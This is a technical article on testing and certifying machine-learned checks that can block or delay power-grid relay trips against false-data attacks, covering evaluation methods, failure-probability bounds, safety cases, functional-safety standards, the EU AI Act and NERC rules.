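The most direct way to defeat the attacker's second aim is to let the check delay a trip but not cancel it, as the disturbance detectors in commercial relays do. The table is based on a two-cycle delay on a 50 Hz grid and false data that last longer than the delay.

| What the check may do | Healthy line, false data | Real fault, false data, relay picks up |
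|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The line trips | The line trips |
| Block the trip | The check probably prevents the trip | The fault may stay until backup clears it |
| Delay the trip | The line trips 40 ms later | The line trips up to 40 ms late |

The delay limits the harm that a deceived or poisoned check can do, but it removes most of the protection against a persistent attacker. The delay also has to fit within the clearance time. With the fast equipment in the earlier example, a 40 ms delay would fit at 132 kV, where 59 ms remained, but not at 400 kV, where only 19 ms remained.

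For an ordinary line, where missed trips do much more harm than false ones and attacks are rare, the delay is probably the better choice. A veto is easier to justify in a microgrid where one attack could cut off a hospital, if an independent backup can clear the fault.

The delay is more useful if the relay can obtain better evidence during that time. Mishchenko and colleagues propose a separate wire from the device that digitises the measurements. The wire would confirm a fault in less than a millisecond, and a signal from the relay at the other end of the line would take a few milliseconds over its own channel. In their design, the relay trips on its own measurements only if the wire confirms the fault. If those measurements are missing or inconsistent, the relay can still trip when the wire and the far relay agree. Both signals could arrive well within 40 ms, so a design that combined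 them with the delay could cancel a trip based on two independent sources instead of one network's classification. In that design, a broken wire would look the same as a healthy line, so the wire would need continuous monitoring. Mishchenko and colleagues have not yet tested their scheme.

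## Testing the check before it can act

The first tests of a check run on a computer, where a wrong answer does no harm. In the last tests, the check receives live data in a substation but is not connected to the breaker. The stages in between should catch problems that would cause harm if they were first discovered in service.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated faults and attacks | Error rates over thousands of cases, including rare and dangerous ones | Whether real waveforms resemble the simulated ones |
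| Replay of field recordings | Behaviour with real noise, switching and sensor errors | Behaviour in events that nobody recorded |
| Degraded and missing measurements | Which sensor and link failures mislead the check | How often those failures happen |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Timing, wiring and settings on the actual device | Effects that the simulated grid leaves out |
| Shadow operation | Errors on the utility's own faults | Detection of attacks, since there will probably be none |

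Most published studies stop at the first stage. In *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025) examined 119 studies published between 2020 and 2024. Only 19 (16.0 per cent) used real-world data, and two (1.7 per cent) released their code or models. More than half did not give the sampling frequency, and 23.5 per cent reported no measure of performance beyond a general statement about accuracy.

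The review left out work on false-data injection, so its figures cover research on detecting and locating faults, not on checks against attacks. The microgrid study would have been in the majority because all its faults and attacks were simulated.

### What a study should state

Two studies can report the same accuracy on problems of very different difficulty. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, published in August 2026, therefore lists seven items that every study should state. The table applies them to the microgrid check.

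| Item | What a study should state | The microgrid check |
|---|---|---|
| Protection objective | The decision, and what it means in operation | Confirm or block a differential relay's trip |
| Physical system | The grid, the faults and disturbances, and the source of the data | A simulated microgrid with faults, attacks, and some attacks during switching |
| Measurements | Which signals the model receives, and from where | Local and remote currents |
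| Timing | The length of the data window and its position relative to the event | 10 ms (AC) or 4 ms (DC), centred on pickup |
| Targets and valid samples | How cases get their labels, and which cases count | "Fault" or "attack", for events that cause pickup |
| Training and validation | How the data are divided, and how related cases stay together | A random 80 per cent for training, the rest for testing |
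| Outputs | Errors by type, robustness and running time | Errors by type, one noise level and one approximate response time |

In the framework's own case study, most of the gap between two models' scores for identifying the type of fault came from the spacing of the data windows. The study used the same 9,022 simulated faults as the November 2026 assessment, but the models had to identify each fault's type and its position on the line. With a new window every 5 ms, a boosted tree scored 0.745 at identifying the type and a neural network scored 0.991. With a new window every 10 ms, the tree scored 0.966 and the network 0.983.

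These are F1 scores averaged over all the classes. Plain accuracy would have been misleading here too. No fault begins in most of the windows, so a model that always predicted that no fault begins would have been 89.7 per cent accurate, but its average F1 score would have been only about 0.09.

The framework is a research checklist, and its designers say it does not certify a system for deployment. Researchers can state all seven items and still have tested the wrong events.

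### Near-copies in the test data

A common flaw is to split the data so that nearly identical cases appear in both the training and test sets. The model can then do well on the test by recognising what it has already seen.

*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) measured the effect on a widely used public dataset. The data come from a laboratory grid with two generators, two lines and four relays, where researchers staged attacks such as injecting false data, forging commands and changing relay settings. The dataset's 15 files contain many nearly identical rows.

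| How the data were divided | Best detector's average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Rows assigned at random | 0.905 |
| Whole files kept out of training | 0.594 |
| Random guessing, for comparison | about 0.50 |

The detector did very well in the first test but only a little better than guessing in the second. Five earlier studies of the same dataset had reported scores between 0.89 and 0.94, and all five took both training and test rows from every file. Some of the drop may occur because a new file can also contain conditions that were not in the training data. The drop was smaller on the other datasets that Islam and Shihavuddin tried.

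Saber and colleagues divided their data by whole events, which avoids the worst form of this problem. However, they simulated faults at nine positions along the line, 10 per cent of its length apart, and then shuffled them. Suppose that a test fault halfway along the line has two neighbours, at 40 and 60 per cent, that are otherwise identical. Each neighbour had an 80 per cent chance of going into the training set, so the chance that at least one of them did is

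1 − 0.2² = 96 per cent

If the simulations were arranged this way, the test mostly showed that the network could fill in the gaps between familiar faults.

A harder test keeps a whole group of cases out of training, such as every fault above a certain impedance or every attack of one kind. In the framework's case study, a neural network trained on the lower 80 per cent of the fault resistance range scored 0.975 on the highest fifth, compared with 0.991 in the ordinary test. The loss was small, but the resistances only went up to 10 ohms, so the new faults were not very different from those in training.

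A designer can also leave one relay's data out of training and use it for testing. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (2026) examines models trained at one relay and tested at another, where the measurements have different statistical properties. It looks at false positives and false negatives separately because the two may not change equally. For a blocking check, these are wrongful blocks and missed blocks, so a small change in overall accuracy could hide a dangerous shift from one to the other. Saber and colleagues could train their shared network on 31 of the AC relays and test it on the remaining one.

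### Replaying field recordings

Simulated datasets often leave out transformer energisation and other harmless disturbances. Field recordings are the most direct way to find out how a check responds to these disturbances.

In *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection*, Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2026) used 12,053 recordings from the 90 kV network of RTE, the French transmission operator. Each recording lasts about 3.3 seconds and contains three voltages and three currents. RTE supplied no labels showing which recordings contained faults.

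The detector uses written rules instead of machine learning. It looks for signs of a fault, such as unbalanced currents, a rise in current or a drop in voltage, and gives each sign a weight. Its main path reports a fault only if the total weight is high enough and the evidence persists for most of four cycles (80 ms). Other rules reject patterns typical of switching or resonance. A faster path looks for the abrupt changes that a fault to ground causes.

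The detector reported a fault in 5,959 recordings, or 49.4 per cent. The researchers then reviewed 300 recordings by hand. Their published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Reviewer's finding | Detector reported a fault | Detector reported nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 141 | 5 |
| No fault, or detector marked the wrong moment | 37 | 117 |

The detector found 96.6 per cent of the faults, but about one in five of its reports was wrong. Most of the wrong reports came from switching and other transients that looked like faults. A much simpler detector, which measured only how fast the current changed, found 39.7 per cent of the faults.

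The researchers chose many of the 300 recordings to cover each part of the detector's logic, so these figures are not rates for the French grid. The reviewers could see the detector's answer while they judged each recording, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. A utility that labels its own recordings should hide the check's answer until an engineer has decided what happened.

The detector would be too slow to supervise a relay when it needs the full 80 ms. The recordings are more useful. They could test a check that relies on local measurements, such as the transient monitor described earlier, but not the microgrid check, which needs currents from both ends of a line. For a differential relay, the utility would need matching recordings from both ends with a common clock.

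Replay is also limited because a recording cannot change in response to the check. If the check blocks a trip that the relay actually issued, the recording still shows the breaker opening and the current stopping, so replay cannot show what the fault would have done had the breaker stayed closed.

### Degraded and missing measurements

Next, the designer deliberately corrupts the measurements. The framework's case study trained two models on clean data and then added noise, clipped the currents to imitate a saturated sensor, or shifted the relays' clocks. In a separate test, the models received data from only one of the eight relays.

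| Condition | Fault type score, neural network | Fault type score, boosted tree | Position error, neural network | Position error, boosted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data from all relays | 0.991 | 0.745 | 10.2% | 14.8% |
| Noise at about 32% of the signal | 0.982 | 0.274 | 12.6% | 15.8% |
| Currents clipped at 30% of their peak | 0.959 | 0.534 | 24.4% | 20.6% |
| Clock shifts of four samples (0.6 ms) | 0.983 | 0.682 | 15.1% | 15.3% |
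| One relay only | 0.986 | 0.734 | 22.2% | 23.2% |

On clean data, the neural network located faults better than the boosted tree, but it did worse with clipped currents. Noise barely affected how well the network identified the fault type, but the tree's score fell sharply. A designer who chose between them using only clean data could therefore choose the wrong model.

A companion study, *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues, 2025), removed parts of the data. Without any voltages, a neural network still identified the fault type almost perfectly, but its error in locating the fault rose from 7.8 to 20.6 per cent of the line's length. Removing one of the three phases lowered the fault type score more, from 0.99 to between 0.85 and 0.87. The network seems to depend on comparing the phases. Saber and colleagues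 designed their check to use the same kind of comparison, so a lost phase is an obvious test for it.

Gaps of 5 to 20 ms in the data made almost no difference in the companion study, where the network had a 50 ms window and even a 20 ms gap left it with 30 ms of data. That result does not apply to the microgrid check, because a 5 ms gap would remove half of its AC window.

Saber and colleagues tested their check against one kind of degradation, random noise at about 1 per cent of the signal. Before the check could go into a substation, someone would have to test it with saturated sensors, missing packets, clock errors and a lost phase, both during real faults and on a healthy line. The results should give wrongful blocks and missed blocks separately.

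### Hardware in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a computer simulates the grid in real time and sends the resulting voltages and currents to a physical device. When the device orders a trip, the simulated breaker opens and the simulation continues, so engineers can see the effects of the device's decision, which they can't see in a replay.

In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Protection Validation for Dominion Energy Blackstart Operations*, Dorado-Rojas, Vanfretti and colleagues tested two commercial relays this way for Dominion, a utility in Virginia. Dominion wanted to know whether its protection would work while it restarted the grid after a blackout, when the grid is much weaker than the one engineers chose the settings for. An amplifier turned the simulator's output into real signals for the relays, which ran the same settings as in the field.

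The researchers used physical relays because a software model can behave differently from the relay it represents. Such a model usually leaves out the conversion of signals into numbers and the relay's internal communications, and an earlier study had found different trip times for a relay and its model.

Dorado-Rojas and colleagues also tested events that were not faults. When they energised a transformer, the relay correctly did not trip, despite the large inrush current. They also tested a power swing, a slow oscillation between generators that a distance relay can mistake for a fault. They produced it by changing the gain of a generator's voltage regulator until small disturbances took a long time to die away. The swings stayed well outside the relay's trip zones. They note that the results apply only to the system they tested.

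The microgrid study's hardware test was less demanding. The relay logic and the neural network both ran inside the simulator, on one core of a server processor, while another core simulated the grid. An oscilloscope measured when the answer came out. This shows the network is small enough to run in real time on that processor, but the test did not include a commercial relay. A utility would need to test with the relay model it intends to use, the check running on its final hardware, and the trip circuit wired as in the substation. The test should include a crashed check, a late answer and a restart, because what happens in these cases depends more on the wiring and the default action than on the network's accuracy.

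In their scoping review, Oelhaf and colleagues concluded that such tests reveal little about real disturbances when all the signals are simulated, and that they become much more valuable with real fault recordings. A utility could use recordings to test the check's decisions and the simulated grid to test the effects of those decisions.

### How many faults are enough

In shadow operation, the check runs in the substation on live data and records its decisions, but the relay trips as before. Every real fault then tests the check at no risk to the grid. However, faults are rare, and it takes many of them to show that an error is uncommon.

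Suppose the check wrongly blocks a share p of needed trips. The chance that it makes no such error in n independent faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were any higher, a clean record of that length would be less than 5 per cent likely.

Saber and colleagues tested their DC check on 120 faults and it blocked none of them, so the upper limit on its rate of wrongful blocks is 3/120, or 2.5 per cent. The published "100 per cent of faults confirmed" is therefore compatible with one wrongful block in every 40 faults. The AC check made one error in 200 faults, so its upper limit is about 2.4 per cent, nearly five times the published rate of 0.5 per cent. If a missed trip does 20 times as much harm as a false one, the AC check would need about one attack for every two faults to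 break even at that upper limit. At the published rate, it would need one for every ten.

To show that the rate is below 0.5 per cent, a utility needs

n = 3/0.005 = 600 faults

without a single error. If errors occur, it needs more. The last column of the table gives the chance that a good check, with a true rate of 0.1 per cent, passes the test.

| Wrongful blocks allowed | Faults needed | Chance that a good check passes |
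|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 55% |
| 1 | 950 | 75% |
| 2 | 1,260 | 87% |
| 3 | 1,550 | 93% |

A utility that plans for exactly 600 faults would reject a good check nearly half the time. Before the test starts, the utility should choose how long it will run and how many errors to allow, because stopping as soon as the results look good would make the limit meaningless.

The faults also have to be independent. In their November assessment, Oelhaf and colleagues obtained 10.4 million decisions from each detector using overlapping windows of 9,022 simulated faults, and they do not treat neighbouring windows as independent. An error-free record would give an upper limit of 0.00003 per cent if each decision counted as a trial, but 0.03 per cent, about a thousand times higher, if only each fault did. In the field, the relays at the two ends of a line respond to the same fault, so together they usually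 count as one trial.

If each relay is exposed to one fault a year, collecting 600 faults takes 600 relay-years. The 32 AC relays in the microgrid study would need about 19 years. A fleet of 300 relays on separate lines could collect them in two years if they all run the same version of the check and their lines are similar enough to combine the results. A simulation can supply 600 faults much faster, but the limit then applies to simulated faults.

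Even a sample of 600 real faults may include too few of the ones that matter most. If one fault in ten has high impedance, the sample contains 60 of them, and even if the check wrongly blocks none of those, the upper limit on its rate of wrongful blocks for such faults is 5 per cent. The microgrid check made most of its wrongful blocks on high-impedance faults, so a utility should calculate the limit for them separately and use staged tests to add more cases.

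Shadow operation also collects some false trips. At the earlier estimate of one false trip for every 18 correct operations, 600 needed trips would come with about 33 unneeded ones from wrong settings, failing sensors and other ordinary causes. If the check would have blocked half of those 33, the 95 per cent range for the share it can block would be roughly 33 to 67 per cent. This estimate is rough, but it would be the first field evidence on whether the check can prevent the false trips that utilities actually have.

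### Staging the attacks

Shadow operation cannot measure how well the check detects attacks, because a fleet could run for years without being attacked. By the same formula, the check must detect all of 150 attacks to show that it misses fewer than 2 per cent of them.

The utility therefore has to stage the attacks. The simplest method is to take recordings of a healthy line from both ends and alter the remote current in software until the relay's equations give a trip. The noise, load and switching are then real, and only the attack is artificial. Altering recordings of real faults in the same way would test a fault combined with false data, which the microgrid study left out.

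Attacks on a laboratory network are a fuller test, because the false messages have to pass through real communication equipment and reach the relay in time. The team that designs the attacks should know how the relay and the check work but should not have built the training data. Otherwise, the same people would choose both the training data and the test attacks.

Staged attacks can replace real ones to test whether the check recognises a given kind of false data, but they cannot show how often real attacks happen, which the break-even calculation needs. They also give a weaker guarantee than the formula suggests, because faults occur regardless of what the check misses, while an attacker who finds a kind of attack that it misses will keep using it.

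For this reason, results for each kind of attack are more useful than an average. Suppose a team stages 30 attacks of each of five kinds and the check catches all 150. The upper limit on the miss rate is 2 per cent overall, but 10 per cent for any one kind. If the check instead catches every attack of four kinds and none of the fifth, it catches 80 per cent on average but offers no protection against an attacker who knows about the fifth.

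The attacks must also be hard enough that a good check performs better than a poor one. Islam and Shihavuddin found that, on two simulated transmission grids, the ordinary test for bad data caught every sample they had altered without regard to the physics of power flow. It also caught samples with added random noise. Detecting such attacks therefore does not show that a learned detector is needed.

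### A fair comparison

To find out what the learning adds, a designer can run the same events through the relay alone, the relay with a simple rule-based check, and the relay with the learned check. Saber and colleagues compared their network with two other learned checks, but not with a simple rule. The local transient monitor or a commercial disturbance detector would be a natural choice for the rule-based check.

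The test events should include weak faults, faults on neighbouring lines, attacks on a healthy line, attacks during a fault, transformer energisation, saturated sensors and corrupted packets. For each arrangement, the designer counts the needed trips that the check blocks and the unneeded trips it lets through, and measures how much it delays the remaining needed trips.

Comparing a neural network tuned for weeks with a rule left at its first setting would be unfair. The designer should tune both with equal care on the same validation data, so that they wrongly block about the same share of faults, and then compare how many false trips each stops. The November assessment compared its detectors similarly, with an equal limit on false indications.

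The two checks should also receive the same information, or the report should state the difference. In the framework's case study, a conventional method that combined measurements from both ends of the line located faults with an error of 5.4 per cent, about half the neural network's 10.2 per cent. But the conventional method also received the line's electrical properties and the identity of the faulty line. The result therefore shows only that a formula with this extra information can be more accurate than a network without it.

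Because both checks face the same events, the useful evidence is in the cases where they disagree. Suppose that in 1,000 faults the rule wrongly blocks eight trips and the network three, and that two of these trips are the same. Then the rule alone wrongly blocked six trips and the network alone wrongly blocked one. If the two checks were equally good, each of these seven errors would be equally likely to come from either check, and a split at least this uneven would happen one time in eight. The network may therefore be no better than the rule, even though it made fewer than half as many errors.

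If a larger test still finds no clear difference between the rule and the network, the utility should choose the rule because it is easier to inspect. The network is worth the extra work of testing only if it stops noticeably more false trips or blocks noticeably fewer needed ones.

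## Making the safety case and meeting the rules

Even when a check tests well, the utility must show that the results justify connecting it to a breaker. Engineers usually do this with a safety case, a written argument that uses evidence to support a claim about safety. The safety case starts with the events to prevent and how often the utility could tolerate each one. It then divides the overall claim into smaller ones until a test or an analysis can support each directly.

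### A safety case for a blocking check

Suppose the main claim is that a line's protection, including the check, will clear at least 99 per cent of faults, as NESO requires in Britain. If the relay, its wiring and the breaker already fail to clear 0.6 per cent of faults, the check may prevent at most another 0.4 per cent from being cleared. The utility might allow 0.3 per cent for wrong decisions by the check and 0.1 per cent for times when the check has failed.

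| Claim | Evidence needed | Published evidence for the microgrid check |
|---|---|---|
| The check wrongly blocks at most 0.3% of needed trips | 1,000 faults without an error, with separate results for weak faults | One wrongful block in 200 simulated faults |
| It delays a trip by at most 8 ms | Worst-case timing on the final hardware | One approximate response time |
| It is stuck at "block" at most 0.1% of the time | Hardware failure rates and regular tests of both outputs | None reported |
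| Removing it restores the original protection | Trip tests with the check bypassed and with its power off | None reported |

The third claim depends on how often staff test the check. Suppose its output sticks at "block" once in 100 years and only a test reveals this. On average the failure lasts for half the interval between tests, so with yearly tests the check is stuck for

0.01 × ½ = 0.5 per cent of the time

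This alone exceeds the whole allowance. Monthly tests reduce it to about 0.04 per cent.

The last claim can be false even if the bypass switch works. If the utility lengthened the delays of backup protection to allow time for the check, bypassing the check leaves those longer delays in place. The safety case should therefore list every setting that changed when the check was installed.

### When two failure probabilities can be multiplied

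A utility would like to argue that two components rarely fail together because each rarely fails alone. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed why this is unsafe for two complex programs. Suppose one demand in 100 is difficult, and each program fails on a tenth of the difficult demands and on no others. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one in a million, but they actually fail together on

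0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. It was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The other system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

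Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let a be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and b the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is imperfect does not vary from one demand to the next, so A's failure on a difficult demand says nothing about it. Therefore

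probability that both fail ≤ a × b

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 per cent chance that B is imperfect, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

### What the assessor has to believe

Nobody knows a and b exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the requirements (a = 0.0001, b = 0.001) or misunderstood them (a = 0.0019, b = 0.019). The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, which multiply to 0.00001. But the average of the two products is 0.000018, nearly twice as high, because the high values of a and b occur together.

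Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links come only from problems common to both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared part. They put all of these into one probability, C, and assume that both systems are certain to fail if a common problem exists. The assessor must then believe that C covers every link between the two doubts. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × a × b

The first row of the table is their own example, in which C matches a recommended limit for common causes in Britain's civil nuclear industry. The last row represents a pair that shares a poor sensor.

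| C | a | b | The pair fails at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | once in 50,000 demands |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | once in 100,000 demands |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | once in 990 demands |

Better components reduce the total very little once C dominates it. In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo offer a method that does not assume independent beliefs. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that a is below 0.0001, and 90 per cent sure that b is, can multiply the two bounds and add the two doubts (5 and 10 per cent) to be at least 85 per cent sure that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands.

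The value of b is harder to support than that of a. Random testing can support a value of a down to about 0.0001, but the evidence for b is proof, analysis and simplicity, and Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience in turning these into a probability. They chose a deliberately cautious 1 per cent for b.

### A monitor that acts without need

Littlewood and Rushby also analyse a monitor that watches a working system and raises an alarm, as in the Simplex design. The system becomes dangerous without an alarm at a rate of at most

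M + F × P

where F is the rate of dangerous failures in the working system, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting them, and M is the rate of failures in parts that the two share. Suppose the learned pump controller gives one dangerous command a year, there is one chance in 1,000 that the monitor is imperfect, and their shared gauge fails dangerously once in 100 years. The bound is

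0.01 + 1 × 0.001 = 0.011 a year

or about once in 91 years. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the gauge, so a second gauge would be a better investment than further proof of the monitor.

The monitor may also act without need. The formula for this has the same form, but F becomes the rate at which an imperfect monitor raises unneeded alarms, and P becomes the probability that it is imperfect in this respect. If unneeded action would have serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby want a probability of imperfection of about one in a million, or about one in 1,000 if tests have also shown that unneeded alarms are rare. An unneeded switch to the fallback pump controller only wastes some energy, so a weak claim is enough for that monitor. A blocking check acts without need when it wrongly blocks a trip, so it needs a much stronger claim.

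A 1997 aircraft incident shows that a monitor can do harm while working as specified. As the pilots of an Airbus A300 tried to recover from a series of stalls, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as implausible, and so as a sign that a data link had failed, and triggered a reset. The roll rates were real, and the reset temporarily blanked the pilots' displays. A check for false data could likewise reject true readings during an unusual fault, when they look least plausible.

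In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel although other tanks still held plenty. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms. The investigators recommended that the low-fuel warning never be blocked. A blocking check likewise suppresses one device's signal based on another's output.

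### Why the result favours a small provable monitor

The product a × b is useful only if B might be perfect. Saber and colleagues' network blocked a real fault and let some attacks through in testing, so its probability of imperfection is 1, and the bound on false trips is the relay's own rate of false trips. The network may still prevent many of them, but the safety case has to show this by measuring the relay and network together rather than by using the multiplication rule.

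An engineer can prove that a fixed rule of a few lines does what its specification requires. Writing about learning systems in general, Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that a model's benchmark results do not show that the whole system is safe, and they would concentrate formal proof on parts small enough to specify and check.

Such a rule can also limit the damage that a learned check does. Suppose a simple timer, separate from the network, releases every blocked trip after 40 ms if the relay still detects a fault. Either the network or the timer can now release the trip, which is the arrangement at Sizewell B. If the network wrongly blocks 2.4 per cent of faults, the upper limit calculated from its test results, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the timer is imperfect, the check holds a needed trip for more than 40 ms in at most

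0.024 × 0.01 = 0.00024 of faults

or about one in 4,200, plus C for anything the two share. Without the timer the figure is one in 42. The drawback, as before, is that an attacker who keeps falsifying the readings can outlast the timer.

A proof shows only that a rule meets its specification, and the A300's monitor met its specification too. An assessor has to judge separately whether the rule describes danger correctly.

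### Functional-safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. It grades each function by a safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that rarely have to act, the limits on failure are:

| Level | Fails on fewer than |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 demand in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 demand in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 demand in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 demand in 10,000 |

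Safety integrity levels (SILs) are common for shutdown functions in process plants but less so for grid relays. A check that wrongly blocked 0.5 per cent of needed trips would alone cause five times the failures allowed for a SIL 3 function. If it blocked 2.4 per cent, the function could reach only SIL 1, however good its other parts were.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 hardly mentions AI. Its table of software techniques advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, though a developer may still do so with a documented justification. The same table recommends a separate, differently designed monitor.

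ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, fills part of the gap. It covers AI that carries out a safety function, ordinary safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI used as a design tool. A learned check in a trip circuit belongs to the first group, while a fixed rule that supervises a learned controller belongs to the second. Established methods of proof and testing exist for the second group. The report gives guidance, and its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn that guidance into requirements. The IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508 is helping to write TS 22440, so revisions of the two documents are closely linked.

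IEC 61511 applies these principles to process plants. It requires the control system to be separate enough from the safety system that a failure in one does not disable the other. In the tank example, the existing trip at 10 m should have its own gauge and valve. The standard also lets a plant claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a protective measure inside the ordinary control system. This limit would apply to a Simplex monitor running there, even with a perfect proof. To claim a thousandfold reduction, the plant would have to build the monitor as part of the safety system.

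The same standard treats anything that can interfere with a safety function as part of the safety system. A check that can block a shutdown therefore has to meet the shutdown function's requirements, even if its supplier sells it as an add-on.

The IEC 60255 series sets requirements for relays' electrical safety, resistance to interference, accuracy and operating time. Manufacturers test each protective function against its declared characteristic. These tests cover only the relay, so a utility that adds a check has to measure the operating time of the relay and check together. The series has no established test for how often a trained network mistakes a fault for an attack.

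*Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), by PSRC, the relaying committee of the engineers' association IEEE, gives criteria for accepting AI in the field, including gradual introduction, tests of the main risk scenarios and redundancy in case of failure.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these systems include safety components used to run electricity, gas, water and heating supplies, road traffic or essential digital networks. The developer must manage risks, control the quality of training and test data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. For critical infrastructure, the developer assesses compliance itself, without an outside body.

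The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and changed the definition of a safety component. A safety component is now one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or one whose failure endangers them. Systems used solely to improve performance or efficiency do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

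A learned controller that saves pumping energy could therefore be classified either way. Its developer can reasonably argue that its failure endangers nobody if an independent monitor and the existing trip keep the tank safe whatever the controller does, but not if the controller is the only thing preventing an overflow.

Systems on the market before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers later units of the same type and model, so a manufacturer that sold one unit of a check before that date could keep selling the same model. Retraining the network on new faults might end the exemption, which unfortunately gives manufacturers a reason not to update an outdated network. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were previously exempt.

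### Whether a check against false data is only a cybersecurity component

A recital in the AI Act's introductory text, which explains the law's purpose, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The supplier of a check like the one by Saber and colleagues could argue that this exclusion applies, because the check's only purpose is to detect falsified measurements.

The argument is weak if the check can block a trip. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidance, explains that a system can become a safety component because of its purpose or the consequences of its failure. If a blocking check fails, a fault can stay connected. The network mainly blocked trips for high-impedance faults, which include broken conductors lying on the ground that can electrocute people or start fires.

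There is no test evidence that backup protection clears the particular faults the microgrid check tends to block. With that evidence, the supplier could reasonably argue that backup removes the danger.

| Design | Probable status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A learned detector that only warns of false data | Cybersecurity component |
| A learned check that can delay a trip by 40 ms | Uncertain, and dependent on whether the delay could endanger anyone |
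| A learned check that can block a trip | Safety component, so high-risk |
| A fixed rule written by engineers | Probably not an AI system |

The last row follows from another recital, which excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. This exclusion gives developers a legal reason to prefer a simple monitor.

No court has tested these readings of the law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A supplier of a blocking check should probably plan for the high-risk duties, because much of the evidence those duties require belongs in the safety case anyway.

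### NERC's rules on misoperations and coordination

NERC's standards apply to the bulk power system, generally at 100 kV and above, so they would not cover the 33-bus microgrid. On a transmission line, a check wired into the trip circuit would probably count as part of the protection system, because NERC's definition includes the control circuits that lead to the breaker.

When protection opens a breaker, standard PRC-004 requires the breaker's owner to determine within 120 days whether its equipment misoperated. Once the owner finds the cause of a misoperation, it normally has 60 days to prepare a corrective plan. When a check blocks a false trip, no breaker opens, so this review does not start. The utility would have to keep its own record of blocked trips to know whether the check was working.

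PRC-027 requires utilities to have a process for developing settings and to study the coordination of certain functions at least every six years or when fault currents have changed substantially. These include many distance and overcurrent functions, which often provide the backup. Differential functions are excluded because they respond only to faults on their own line and do not have to wait for neighbouring relays. A check that may delay or block the differential relay makes the backup's timing more important, so the utility should include the check in those studies even where the standard does not require it.

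### Whether a blocked trip cleared by backup is a misoperation

Saber and colleagues expect backup protection to clear any fault that their check wrongly leaves connected. Whether the check's error counts as a misoperation depends on which backup acts.

NERC's definition of a misoperation, as ReliabilityFirst quotes it, concerns a failure of the "Composite Protection System", which is all the protection that serves one piece of equipment, such as a line. It includes a second relay on that line but excludes backup provided by other equipment's protection. If one component fails and the rest still clear the fault correctly, there is no misoperation. A slow trip during a fault counts as one only if the delay causes other equipment's protection to operate.

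| What happens after a wrongful block | Misoperation? |
|---|---|
| Another relay or function on the same line clears the fault, and no other protection operates | No |
| Protection on the same line clears it so late that a neighbouring line also trips | Yes, a slow trip |
| Only the neighbouring line's protection clears it | Yes, a failure to trip |

A check could therefore block needed trips repeatedly without adding to NERC's official count, as long as local backup worked each time. The equipment would still be exposed to a longer fault, and if the backup later failed, the fault would stay connected. The safety case should count every wrongful block, including those NERC doesn't count.

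### Guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The voluntary guidance advises operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a task needs it, decide who is responsible for it, and keep human oversight and a safe way to fail. It urges particular caution about letting language models make safety decisions.

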